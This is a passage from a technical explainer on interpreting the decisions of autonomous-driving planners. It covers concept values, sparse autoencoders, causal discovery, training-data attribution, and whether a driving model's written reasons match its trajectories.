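Removing the cone proved that the car would stop without it, but not that the phantom vehicle caused the stop. The evidence for that is the concept value itself. An engineer with the log could test it by setting the value to zero, recomputing the scores and checking whether the planner now drives on. To find out what in the empty road produced the high value, she could compute an attribution for the concept value instead of the stop score. The heat map would then mark the parts of the image that produced it.

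In the most instructive of the three tests, the car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis found that the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and that a rule-based backup had stopped the car. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026), a newsletter's account of the *Nature* paper, reports that the perception system had detected the cyclist correctly. The experimental planner was not configured to receive cyclists as an input.

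A closed-loop test that recorded only collisions would have passed this car every time, because the backup worked. But the planner contributed nothing to safety around cyclists, so a cyclist in a position that the backup's rules didn't cover would have had no protection. An engineer should therefore log the planner's trajectory separately from the car's movement and check each against the requirement.

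A low concept value alone doesn't explain such a case. The planner may have no information about the cyclist, or it may have the information in a form the classifier doesn't detect. Deleting the cyclist from the recorded input distinguishes these possibilities. If the planned trajectory doesn't change at all, the planner was not using information about her.

### How often the labels are right

The concept classifier makes many mistakes. In their 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues reported that it had 54 per cent accuracy and 23 per cent precision, so more than three in four of its detections were false alarms. According to The Rundown AI, the supplementary results of the *Nature* version still show errors in concept classification.

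Even fairly good classifiers often have low precision for rare concepts, as do rules that predict rare failures. An engineer who searches a fleet's logs for braking near cyclists may therefore have to discard most of the results.

A concept value can be wrong about the scene and still correctly explain the planner's decision. When the car braked at the cone, the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" did not match the road. If the scoring layer used that value, it still correctly describes the planner's error, which is what the engineer wants to find. The accuracy figures compare the concepts with human labels of the scene, so they don't measure faithfulness.

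This defence works only if the scores depend on the concepts, and in CW-Net's parallel variant they do not. The classifier runs alongside the planner, so a false detection may be the classifier's own mistake, with no influence on the driving. Kenny and colleagues note that the parked-car test used this variant. Its result is therefore weaker evidence about why the car stopped than it would be if the concepts had determined the scores.

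### Predicting the car's behaviour

Kenny and colleagues also tested whether the concepts help people predict what the car will do. The preprint reported on 120 participants. The *Nature* version has different samples. According to The Rundown AI, one online study had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and a separate study of situational awareness had 99 people after attention checks.

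In the 99-person study, participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concept explanations than with information about speed and steering, including during surprising events. This is a harder comparison than in the experiment on OCTET's counterfactual images, where the control group had no explanations. The result suggests that concepts give people information they can't work out from the car's movement alone.

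Motional recorded the scenes on real drives in Las Vegas, but people were driving the car, so the test was open-loop. The studies also measured prediction, and someone can predict a stop correctly without knowing its cause. In the cyclist test, anyone who expected the car to stop because it had always stopped before would have been right.

### What else a concept value can carry

Tomov, one of CW-Net's developers, goes beyond claiming that its explanations are useful and calls them "causally faithful", because the final stage of the planner acts only on the concepts. Tomov contrasts them with explanations in ordinary language that may not be accurate. The claim has some merit, because CW-Net's main design uses the concept values to calculate the planner's choice, whereas an attribution map is an estimate made afterwards. Anyone with the weights can change a concept value and compute exactly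 what the planner would have chosen.

In the cyclist test, the car braked because of the backup, which doesn't use the concepts. This contradicts the same account's claim that "if the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The guarantee covers the planner's scores, and it covers the car's behaviour only when nothing downstream overrides those scores.

A larger problem is that a number called "close to cyclist" can contain information about other things, which researchers call concept leakage or information leakage. Ultralytics' *Concept bottleneck models* explains that this can occur when the last stage receives probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. A probability can take many values, and training can use the differences between them to pass on any information that improves the final score.

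Suppose that wet tarmac raises the cyclist value in the planner from the table. On a dry road, a cyclist at a certain distance gives "keep going" a cyclist value of 0.5. That trajectory scores −0.04, against −0.10 for "brake", so the car drives on. On a wet road, with the cyclist at the same distance, the value is 0.7 and the car brakes, so the water changed the decision. But a dashboard that lights up at 0.5 or above shows "close to cyclist" in both cases, and an engineer reading it would conclude that the car brakes for cyclists.

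She could detect this leak by rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 and recomputing the scores. In this example, "keep going" then scores −0.4 on both roads and "brake" scores 0, so the car brakes whether the road is wet or dry. The decision no longer flips, which shows that it had depended on the fine differences between values. But rounding also removes legitimate differences. A cyclist two metres away is a better reason to brake than one ten metres away, and a planner with rounded concepts can't distinguish them. Information can also still leak after rounding, because combinations of yes-or-no concepts can encode something else.

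The preprint's figures give a reason to suspect leakage in CW-Net. Kenny and colleagues report that the part that ranks trajectories is 94 to 95 per cent accurate, although more than three-quarters of the concept detections it works from were wrong. If the ranking used only the concepts' labelled meanings, errors on that scale should have made it much less accurate. This inference isn't certain, because precision depends on the threshold for counting a detection, and a probability can be on the wrong side of that threshold while still varying with the real distance to a cyclist. Comparing the ranking accuracy with and without rounding the probabilities would help to settle the question.

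Other researchers have tried to limit leakage by using fewer concepts. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a method for image classifiers that limits each prediction to five concepts. An algorithm extracts the concepts from the trained network, and a language model names them. The method was more accurate than other concept-based classifiers at identifying birds and skin lesions, but less accurate than classifiers with no concept layer. Leakage remains a problem, and the researchers suggest that future work could block it by adding further concept layers.

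### The wrapped planner is a new planner

In the main design, the planner that an engineer can read differs from the original because it has a new last stage, trained to imitate the old one. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1 per cent of leading planning algorithms, so the change reduces performance little on average. That average doesn't show whether the old and new planners make the same decision in a given scene.

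The original planner and its imitation are most likely to disagree near the decision boundary. If each of the imitation's scores lies within ε of the original's, then in the worst case the best trajectory loses ε and the second best gains ε, so the two planners are certain to agree only where the original margin is larger than 2ε. In the earlier example of the zebra crossing at dusk, the original planner scored "keep 40 km/h" at 0.62 and "brake before the line" at 0.57. Errors of 0.03 in opposite directions change these scores to 0.59 and 0.60, so the imitation brakes where the original drives on.

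The explanation therefore transfers least well in the scenes that matter most to someone studying the boundary. If a company wraps a planner only for analysis and continues to drive with the original, the wrapped planner is a surrogate model and, as with any surrogate, the explanation may not describe the original. The parallel variant avoids this problem by leaving the planner untouched, but it loses the causal link between concepts and scores that the wrapped planner has.

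Driving with the wrapped planner resolves the mismatch, provided the company tests it as a new release. Evidence from the original planner, such as a boundary found by simulation, doesn't automatically apply to the wrapped one. The quickest check is to run both planners on logged scenes with small margins and list the scenes where they choose differently.

### Finding features without a list

CW-Net can find only concepts that somebody has named and labelled. If a planner brakes for red gleams on facades and no concept describes them, CW-Net will attribute their influence to another concept or miss it. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed mainly to study language models, don't need labelled concepts. Gagvani and colleagues at Purdue University applied them to the end-to-end model whose traffic lights they edited. They believe they are the first to use sparse autoencoders on a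 driving model of this kind.

The model suits the purpose because everything it extracts from the camera image must pass through one list of 384 numbers, called the query. The query initially contains the route intent (straight, left or right) and the car's motion over the past four seconds. Four successive blocks of the network then add information from the image. The model uses the finished query to generate 50 candidate trajectories, each five seconds long, then predicts the error of each and selects the one with the lowest predicted error.

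A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the query as a mixture of a few recurring patterns. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, 24))

x̂ = W_dec z.

Here x is the rescaled query. The encoder computes a strength for each of 384 features. TopK keeps the 24 largest and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any negative values that remain. The decoder has a fixed pattern of 384 numbers for each feature. It multiplies each pattern by its feature's strength and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x.

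Training adjusts the encoder and decoder, but not the planner, to make x̂ as close to x as possible. An extra loss term reactivates features that have fallen out of use. At most 24 features can describe each scene, so training favours patterns that recur across many scenes, which are more likely to match something a person can recognise. Gagvani and colleagues used 415,663 queries for training and 106,360 for evaluation.

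The resulting features are numbered but have no names. To find out what they respond to, the researchers looked for features that tend to be active in the same scenes. They left out features active in fewer than one scene in 200 or in more than half of all scenes, which reduced the number from 384 to 258. They then linked every pair whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.35, which produced four groups containing 161 features in total.

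One group was most active in slow or stationary scenes with a straight route, and another in fast driving straight ahead. The other two corresponded to left and right turns at low speed. When the researchers assigned each scene to its most active group and labelled the groups by majority vote, they recovered the route intent in 98.3 per cent of scenes. The rate was 99.8 per cent for straight routes, 92.9 per cent for left turns and 86.4 per cent for right turns.

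The overall figure sounds better than it is, because always answering "straight" would have scored between 78 and 89 per cent. The three separate rates imply that this share of the scenes had a straight route. Route intent is also one of the planner's inputs, and the researchers put it into the query. Recovering it usefully confirms that the autoencoder preserves information, but it reveals nothing new about the planner.

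The groups also depend on the correlation threshold. At 0.20, nearly all the features merge into one group, and at 0.40 there are six groups. The four main groups remain at 0.40, however, and a method that needs no threshold put 94.3 per cent of the features in the same groups.

### How much comes from the camera

A planner can do well on recorded drives by continuing the car's current motion, without much use of the image. Gagvani and colleagues measured how much their features depend on each input. They ran each of 9,000 images with all three route intents and with two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs and their interactions. An interaction, such as "image and route intent", is the variation that arises because the effect of one input depends on the other.

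| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Car's past motion | 24.0% |
| Route intent and past motion together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and route intent together | 7.2% |
| Image and past motion together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

The image is involved in about a third of the variation, including 14.3 per cent that it accounts for alone. The other two thirds does not depend on what the camera recorded, so it is risky to interpret these features as a description of the scene.

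The shares don't measure how much each input matters to safety. A red light might change only a few features slightly and still be the sole cause of a stop. The shares also depend on the chosen inputs. Past motion would have had a smaller share if the two histories had been more similar than those of a stopped car and a moving one. Some of the input combinations make little sense on a road, such as a left-turn instruction where there is nowhere to turn.

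Edited images give more direct evidence about the scene. An automatic procedure run on 1,000 scenes produced 615 edits, including 193 traffic lights turned from green to red, 46 added stop signs and 145 added pedestrians. In the red-light example described earlier, a small set of features shifted strongly, and adding a stop sign shifted a different set.

Some edits failed in ways that would mislead an engineer. In one scene, the image editor put the stop sign in an odd place and also deleted parked cars, so a change in the features might have come from either. In another, it added a pedestrian on the pavement, well away from the car's path. In a third, the new stop sign was clear but the planned path shortened only slightly, which may be a fault in the planner and would deserve a closer look.

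### From response to effect

A feature that becomes active at red lights might make the planner brake, but it might also just record the colour without affecting the plan. To separate the two possibilities, Gagvani and colleagues changed features directly, which researchers call steering. They increased the strength of one feature j and left the others alone:

zⱼ′ = max(0, zⱼ + α sⱼ).

The scale sⱼ reflects how much that feature normally varies, and α took the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. The decoder turned the altered features back into a query, and the rest of the planner computed new trajectories and scores from it. For each feature, the researchers used the 64 evaluation scenes in which it was naturally most active.

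Some features had a gradual effect on the planner's output. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations at the highest setting, and braking rose steadily in nearly every case. Feature 228 widened the gap between the scores of the best and second-best trajectories by three standard deviations. This directly affects the planner's margin, though the two trajectories may belong to the same decision.

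Feature 137 belongs to the group of features that are active during fast driving straight ahead, but it has the strongest braking effect of any feature in the network. An engineer who named it after the scenes in which it appears would probably miss that effect.

The same mismatch appears across the features. For red lights, stop signs and added pedestrians, Gagvani and colleagues compared how much the edit changed each of the most responsive features with how much raising that feature changed the braking. The two changes had the same sign in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking. The researchers call the agreement consistently positive but moderate, though it is weak for an engineer who wants to know why the car stopped.

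They found a similar pattern without edited images. Raising features that accompany braking in ordinary scenes tended to increase braking, with a correlation of 0.434, but the direction was right only 56.7 per cent of the time. For the curvature of the path, the correlation was −0.289 and the direction matched in 40.3 per cent of cases, so raising features that normally accompany sharp turns straightened the path more often than not.

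There are several possible reasons. A real red light changes many features together, so raising only one may create a query that no real scene would produce. The steering test also used scenes where the feature was already strong, and those scenes may not have contained traffic lights. Some features may describe a scene without influencing the trajectory. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and they tested only increases. Setting a feature to zero in the scene where the car braked would more directly answer the engineer's question of whether the planner would have stopped without it.

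Another experiment tested whether the features contain information that the planner fails to use. On average, the trajectory it selects ranks only about 17th of the 50 candidates in closeness to the human driver's path. Gagvani and colleagues trained a small network to correct the predicted errors, using the sparse features as part of its input. This reduced the average error of the selected trajectory by 3.44 per cent. In one scene, the original planner accelerated into a junction from a turning lane, while the corrected one stayed at the red light. The stopping trajectory was already among the candidates, so the original planner's mistake was in how it scored them.

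The unprocessed query worked nearly as well, with a reduction of 2.74 per cent, so the sparse features give a small practical advantage over the raw activations. No experiment like OCTET's planted-flaw test has yet examined whether people can use the sparse features to find faults in this model.

These results all come from open-loop tests on a research planner with one camera. Gagvani and colleagues report only one training run for each autoencoder, so it is unknown whether a second run would find the same features. A feature's number has no meaning outside its run. If an engineer traces a needless stop to feature 137 and the company then retrains the planner, she has to train a new autoencoder and search for the feature again, and it may no longer exist as a single feature.

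## Tracing a decision to causes in the scene and in the training data

A feature inside a network can accompany braking without causing it, and so can something on the road. In a fleet's logs, a car may often brake beside parked vans only because vans are common on the streets where it brakes for other reasons. Causal models help to distinguish causes from such correlations. Other methods look for the training examples from which the planner learned to brake.

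### Three levels of causal question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Association, P(y | x), is the probability of y among cases where x was observed. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y if somebody sets x. A counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′), is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened instead. No amount of data from a lower level is enough to answer a question from a higher one without further assumptions.

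Suppose a car approaches 1,000 crossings, half of them on busy streets and half on quiet ones. The numbers are invented.

| Street | Parked van | Approaches | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Yes | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| Busy | No | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Quiet | Yes | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Quiet | No | 400 | 40 (10%) |

The car brakes on 60 per cent of approaches with a van and 20 per cent of those without, a difference of 40 points. But on busy streets alone, or quiet streets alone, a van raises the braking rate by only 10 points. Most of the 40-point difference arises because busy streets have more vans and also more reasons to brake. The type of street is a confounder, a common cause of both the van's presence and the braking.

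To estimate what would happen if somebody parked a van at every crossing, the engineer weights each type of street, z, by how common it is overall:

P(brake | do(van)) = Σ_z P(brake | van, z) P(z) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Without any vans, the same sum gives 0.35. This is correct only if street type is the sole confounder, and Pearl points out that the data can't confirm that assumption in such a case. If vans also gather near schools, the estimate is wrong, and an engineer can't detect the error from the table. An engineer with a simulator can avoid the assumption by adding vans at randomly chosen crossings.

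### Equations for what would have happened

Suppose the car braked beside a van one evening. We can't tell from the 10-point average whether it would have braked without the van, because the van may have been decisive on some evenings and irrelevant on others.

A structural causal model can. It consists of a graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable:

Vⱼ = fⱼ(parents of Vⱼ, Uⱼ).

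The parents are the variable's direct causes in the graph, and Uⱼ stands for everything the model leaves out. In the example, let B be 1 on a busy street and V be 1 when a van is present. The planner computes

s = 0.5B + 0.1V + U

and brakes when s ≥ 0.9. If U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this equation produces exactly the percentages in the table.

The do-operator changes the model. To compute do(V = 0), the engineer deletes the arrow from the type of street to the van, sets V to 0 everywhere and leaves the other equations unchanged. A counterfactual needs an extra first step, as *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) explains. The engineer works out U from what happened, then makes the change and recomputes the result.

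Suppose the log records a busy street, a van and a score of 0.95, so U was 0.35. Without the van, the score would have been 0.85 and the car would have driven on. On another evening with the same street and van, the score was 1.3, so U was 0.7. Without the van, the score would have been 1.2 and the car would still have braked. The van was decisive in 50 of the 300 cases where the car braked beside one.

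To test how the van affected the planner alone, an engineer can delete the van from the log and rerun the software. But a pedestrian who stepped out from behind the van might have waited at the kerb if she could have seen the car, and predicting that requires an equation for pedestrian behaviour.

### Learning the graph from test data

Engineers can draw the causal graph from their own knowledge or use an algorithm to infer it from data. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) explains one of the oldest such algorithms, the PC algorithm, with a four-variable example. In a driving version of that example, fog and low sun each reduce a detector's confidence, and low confidence makes the planned path deviate.

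The PC algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes the link between fog and sun because they occur independently. Fog correlates with path deviation, but not among scenes with equal detector confidence, so PC removes that link too. It removes the link between sun and deviation for the same reason. The three remaining links connect confidence to fog, sun and deviation.

PC then adds arrows to the links. Fog and sun were independent without holding confidence fixed, as expected if both cause confidence, so both arrows point to it. The last arrow must then run from confidence to deviation. If it ran the other way, deviation would be a separate cause of confidence and would not correlate with fog, but it does. When the data fit both directions, PC leaves the link without an arrow.

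Each removal depends on a statistical test. A common choice, Fisher's z-test, uses the correlation r between two variables after allowing for k others, in n rows of data:

z = √(n − k − 3) · ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

PC keeps the link if z is far enough from zero. The cut-off depends on α, the chance that the test finds a link between two unrelated variables. At α = 0.01 the cut-off is 2.58. With 100 rows of data, a correlation of about 0.26 reaches it. PC treats any weaker result as independence, although there may have been too little data to detect a link.

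PC also assumes that no hidden variable causes two of the measured ones, and that effects never cancel out. Both assumptions often fail on a road. Rain reduces grip, which lengthens the stopping distance, but it may also make the planner slow down, which shortens it. If the two effects balance, rain and stopping distance look unrelated. Exact balance is rare, but near balance is enough to mislead a test. In simulations with 1,000 random models of ten variables, *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) found that near balance can be very common.

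Missing one dependence can also reverse an arrow elsewhere in the graph. Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, give the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which each step has a strength of 0.2, so the effect of X on Z is only 0.04. If the test misses that effect, PC treats X and Z as independent causes of Y and draws the second arrow backwards. The result agrees with every test that PC ran, so the mistake can't be detected from the output. If the variables were fog, detector confidence and braking, an engineer would notice that the graph shows braking lowering the detector's confidence, but she might miss the same error among less familiar variables.

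### The 1,996-clip experiment

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) tested a learned graph on a driving VLA from NVIDIA, their employer. Their paper, *Output Type Before Quality*, mainly proposes 19 criteria for safety evidence. For the test, they used 1,996 recorded clips and seven kinds of image change (brightness, darkness, Gaussian noise, fog, motion blur, rain and sensor occlusion) at several severities. Each clip appears once unchanged and 39 times altered, for a total of 79,840 rows. *Lost in Fog*, a companion study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), describes how such changes work. For example, they brighten a scene by multiplying the image's intensity by 1.6 in every camera at once.

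The researchers knew which change they had made to each clip, so they could check the answers.

| Method | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing clean and altered clips | Detect that a change affects the trajectory | 7 of 7 |
| Learned graph, α = 0.01 | Link a change to trajectory deviation | 3 of 7 |
| Learned graph, α = 0.05 | Link a change to trajectory deviation | 4 of 7 |
| SHAP | Rank the active change among the top five features | 52.9% of matched silent failures |
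| Diagnosis from downstream signals | Name the active change | 30.4% correct |

The graph linked brightness, darkness and noise to the deviation. The looser test, at α = 0.10, added fog but not motion blur, rain or occlusion. A silent failure here is a case where the end of the trajectory moved by more than a metre while the model's written reasons stayed the same. The diagnosis result is no better than chance, because always guessing the most common answer would have been right 30.8 per cent of the time.

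The simple comparison did best because the researchers had altered the clips themselves. Each altered clip had an original to compare it with, so there was no confounder to remove and no need for a causal graph. Road logs lack these matched pairs, which is the reason to try learning a graph from them. But the graph failed here under easier conditions than those in a fleet log.

Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the missing links to the test, because separate measurements confirmed that the effects exist. The three changes it missed had smaller effects, and their severity columns were at least 92 per cent zeros because each column is zero whenever a different change is active. This layout may also have hidden effects in another way. Thirty-nine of every 40 rows are altered, so a zero in the rain column usually means blur or noise rather than a clean image. If rain moves the trajectory by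 six metres and the other rows also average six, rain has no correlation with deviation, and PC deletes the link at once. Priyadershi and colleagues suggest fitting each type of change separately or using a more flexible test.

Repeating the analysis wouldn't have exposed the error, because the same three changes reached trajectory deviation in all ten random splits of the data. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which learns causal graphs from driving tests, checks its estimated effects by adding a random common cause and by removing a random part of the data. Such checks can reveal an unstable effect, but they can't add a link missing from the graph.

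One silent failure shows how the tools can give different explanations. The researchers brightened the images as the car approached a stop signal at low speed. The trajectory deviation was 32.37 metres, more than twice the threshold for the worst quarter of cases. *Lost in Fog* combines the error over 64 points of the path, and if this figure does the same, the deviation is about four metres per point. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, behind features such as the shape of the trajectory. The causal model could get the brightness change from the clip's label, but the anomaly it detected in the data was a downstream symptom.

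SHAP's 52.9 per cent also calls for caution because the scores explain a separate statistical model that predicts trajectory deviation, and that model accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in new clips. Priyadershi and colleagues still accept that a correlational screen can be more useful in practice than a weak causal model, provided nobody presents the screen's output as proof of cause.

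### Simulating other futures

A fixed causal graph is hard to use for traffic because the vehicles that affect a decision change from one second to the next. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a method that works without a causal graph. It needs only a model that can simulate how the traffic might continue from a given moment.

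In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car changes lanes. To explain the lane change, CEMA rewinds the scene to a point before it happened. It then simulates 100 futures in which the other vehicles may choose different destinations and paths, and the planner responds anew in each. CEMA labels each future y = 1 if the car changes lanes and y = 0 if it doesn't.

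CEMA then looks for two kinds of reason. For the planner's goals, it compares the average rewards r with and without the action:

E[r | y = 1] − E[r | y = 0].

Here the largest difference was in travel time. To explain the influence of other vehicles, the method describes their behaviour with yes-or-no features such as "decelerates" or "slower than our car", and fits a logistic regression that predicts y from them. It treats the features with the largest weights as the causes. Suppose the vehicle ahead slows down in 60 of the futures, and the car changes lanes in 54 of those but in only 6 of the other 40. Slowing down then gets a large weight. Braking by a bus behind the car gets almost no weight if it happens equally often whether or not the car changes lanes.

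CEMA's answers agreed with expert explanations in all four scenarios that Gyevnar and colleagues tested. It still found the main causes when they increased the traffic in the lane-change scenario to 20 vehicles, which produced 180 features. Its ranking of causes was also robust to using far fewer than 100 simulations and to less accurate predictions of the other drivers.

The results are encouraging, but the test was small. The expert explanations came from the paper that introduced the planner, which shares an author with the CEMA paper, so they are well informed but not independent. The planner also searches through named manoeuvres and had full information about nearby vehicles. Applying CEMA to an end-to-end model would require simulated camera images for every future, and CEMA could not identify a missed detection as a cause unless its features included detections.

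The regression still relies on correlations, although they come from simulated worlds. Some of its features describe the period during and after the lane change, so they can be results of the manoeuvre. For example, whether another vehicle is "slower than our car" depends partly on how fast the car itself drives. CEMA also resamples everything after the rewind, so it finds what tends to produce a lane change from that point. To learn whether this lane change would have happened without the other vehicle, the engineer should delete that vehicle and rerun the planner.

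Gyevnar and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate explanations. The raters scored CEMA's at least as highly as the best ones written by other participants, and people trusted the car slightly more after reading explanations. Neither result shows that the explanations are correct.

### Replaying the training log

None of this explains why the planner responds to a slow vehicle as it does. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, the record of its past mistakes partly explains its behaviour. *D'BEAST* tests this on a simulated car that drives a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian.

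The car's policy is a table. Seven features, including speed, position in the lane and the gap to the nearest object, define the state s. For each state, the table holds a value Q(s, a) for each of nine actions, such as "left and brake", and the car takes the action with the highest value. After each action in training, one entry changes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, γ the weight on future rewards and α the step size (not the threshold of the causal tests). The vehicle earns a reward for driving forward, loses 100 points for leaving the road and loses 1 point for lesser faults such as failing to yield.

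The researchers logged every update, so they could rebuild the learned table exactly or leave parts out. They compared the complete replay with one that skipped every update involving a hazard and another that kept those updates but cancelled their penalties. The results table gives the number of successful drives from 40 new starting positions.

| Training stage | Complete log | Hazards skipped | Penalties cancelled |
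|---|---|---|---|
| Loop without obstacles | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the other three stages, the results differed by at most two drives. In the first two rows, cancelling the penalties did more harm than skipping the hazards, probably because the car still learned that a risky action had moved it forward but no longer learned the penalty for it.

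To study single decisions, the researchers took 47 moments shortly before one of the altered policies failed. For each moment, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the fully trained car's choice if they were removed or their penalties cancelled. In 46 cases they found a group that made the car choose the failing policy's action, and in 25 cases one experience was enough.

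In one case, the car steered left and braked instead of accelerating straight ahead. During training episode 435, accelerating straight ahead in the same state had taken it off the road. With that experience in the log, "left and brake" led by 6.14 points. Without it, accelerating straight ahead led by 1.49. When only the penalty was removed, "left and brake" still led by 0.48, so the penalty accounted for most of the effect.

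A driving test gave more modest support. In nine valid trials, the fully trained policy took over from a failing one at the explained decision. It reached the goal three times, but never after the explaining experiences were removed. In the other six, it took over less than a second before the car left the road.

The groups may be small partly because the two best actions in the full task typically differed by only 0.009 points. Hazards also made up 22 per cent of that stage's updates, and the researchers didn't skip an equal number of harmless ones for comparison. Editing a log also differs from retraining, because a car that had never been penalised would have explored different roads and made different mistakes.

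The method's precision depends on the lookup table. Each update changes one entry, so replaying all 344,627 updates takes little compute, and an experience affects few decisions beyond its own state. In a neural network, every update can alter millions of shared parameters, so an engineer would have to retrain the network without each group of clips to test that group's effect.

### Estimates for large networks

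Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training example z on a test case z′:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, the network's error on an example. The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in which training on z shifts the parameters, and ∇L(z′) measures how such a shift affects the loss on the test case. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained values. Where it curves sharply, the other examples keep the parameters from moving far, so removing z changes little.

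The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but neural network training seldom does. H is also too large to compute in full. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on small language models. They trained each model with and without the sentences that taught it a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether the approximations ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. An engineer tracing a false stop might likewise get clips that resemble the scene but did not teach the planner to brake.

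*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. This gives a number gᵢ for each training example, and the predicted effect of removing a group of examples is minus the sum of their numbers. Ilyas and Engstrom tested these predictions by removing a random 1 per cent of the data and retraining. For an image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, it was 0.97.

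This result is by far the best evidence that a large network's output can be traced to its training data. However, the method becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and the tests removed random examples, whereas an engineer would remove the most influential ones. Some training procedures also need adjusting before the method works. The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Explaining one output takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, so explaining ten braking decisions would take as much as 30 to 50 training runs. *GUILD* (2026) applies the method to robots that learn by imitation, to find which demonstrations affect their performance.

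In *PAD*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a less computationally intensive approximation to estimate whether each of 208,413 synthetic demonstrations helps or harms an end-to-end driving planner. They sorted the demonstrations into five equal groups by estimated value, then retrained the planner with one group removed at a time. The planner's driving score was 84.31 with all the data. Removing each of the two lowest groups raised it by 0.70 and 1.41 points, while removing the highest lowered it by 1.30. The estimates therefore correctly indicate whether large groups help or harm the planner, but five retrained planners provide little evidence about any single demonstration.

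The values also don't transfer between planner designs. When Xu and colleagues repeated the calculation for three planners, the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.026 to 0.107, so a clip that harms one planner may help another. The two removals of harmful data that raised the average score each still made the planner worse in more than 2,500 test scenes. An engineer who deletes clips to fix a false stop therefore has to retest the retrained planner in all other scenes.

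## Testing whether a model's written reasons match its driving

A vision-language-action model (VLA) also learns what to write from its training data. If many clips pair braking with the sentence "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking", the model learns to produce both. An engineer who finds that sentence in a log can't tell from it whether the car braked because of the lead vehicle.

### One model, two outputs

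A VLA converts camera images into numbers that its language model can process together with text. The language model writes the reason one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the model then produces a trajectory. If o is what the model observes, z the reason and a the trajectory, the two steps are

z ~ p(z | o), then a ~ p(a | z, o).

The observation o appears in both steps, so the trajectory can depend directly on the images and need not depend on the reason.

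Suppose the model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and plans to slow down. The written reason may shape the trajectory, in which case a different sentence would have led to different driving. Or the sentence and the plan may both follow from the same internal state, in which case the sentence is accurate but changing it would not change the plan. Or the sentence may be a plausible explanation learned from annotations. For example, the model may slow down because the road is wet, but mention the pedestrian because its training sentences usually did so when one was in view.

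The model's design affects which of these is possible. AutoVLA generates its trajectory as action tokens after the text, so every word can influence the plan. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models pass the language model's internal state to a separate diffusion decoder. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some other designs produce both text and trajectory from shared visual features, and the trajectory doesn't explicitly depend on the text.

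A model that produces its action and its reason in the same pass through the network can still give a reason that doesn't match its driving, because the two outputs can depend on different parts of the input. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) is therefore wrong to argue that using a single pass "eliminates potential mismatches".

### Annotations that start from the outcome

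A model's written reasons could be just a plausible story because of how the reasons in its training data are produced. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20,000 driving clips with written reasons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted these reasons after being given the path the car went on to drive. Its instructions were to treat that path as the truth and to interpret any conflicting evidence in a way that justified it. If a driver braked for something outside the cameras' view, the draft would still have to cite something visible as the reason.

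Human experts then corrected the drafts and removed ambiguous cases. Before correction, they agreed with 84.69 per cent of the decision annotations. But a reviewer can check only whether an explanation fits the scene and the path, not whether it was the driver's reason. Huang and colleagues warn that a high score on their benchmark means agreement with a verified explanation, "not evidence that the model has recovered a causal decision process".

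Training a driving model to write reasons can improve its planning even when the reasons don't guide the car. This training raised the planning score of Huang and colleagues' model from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100, although the model wrote no reasons during the test. Its trajectory decoder reads only the features of the images and the prompt, so a written reason could not have affected the plan. Learning to write reasons must have improved those features. Huang and colleagues also trained a version whose decoder reads the generated reasons. It scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for the equivalent model without them, and took 8.5 times as long.

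### Disturbing the cameras

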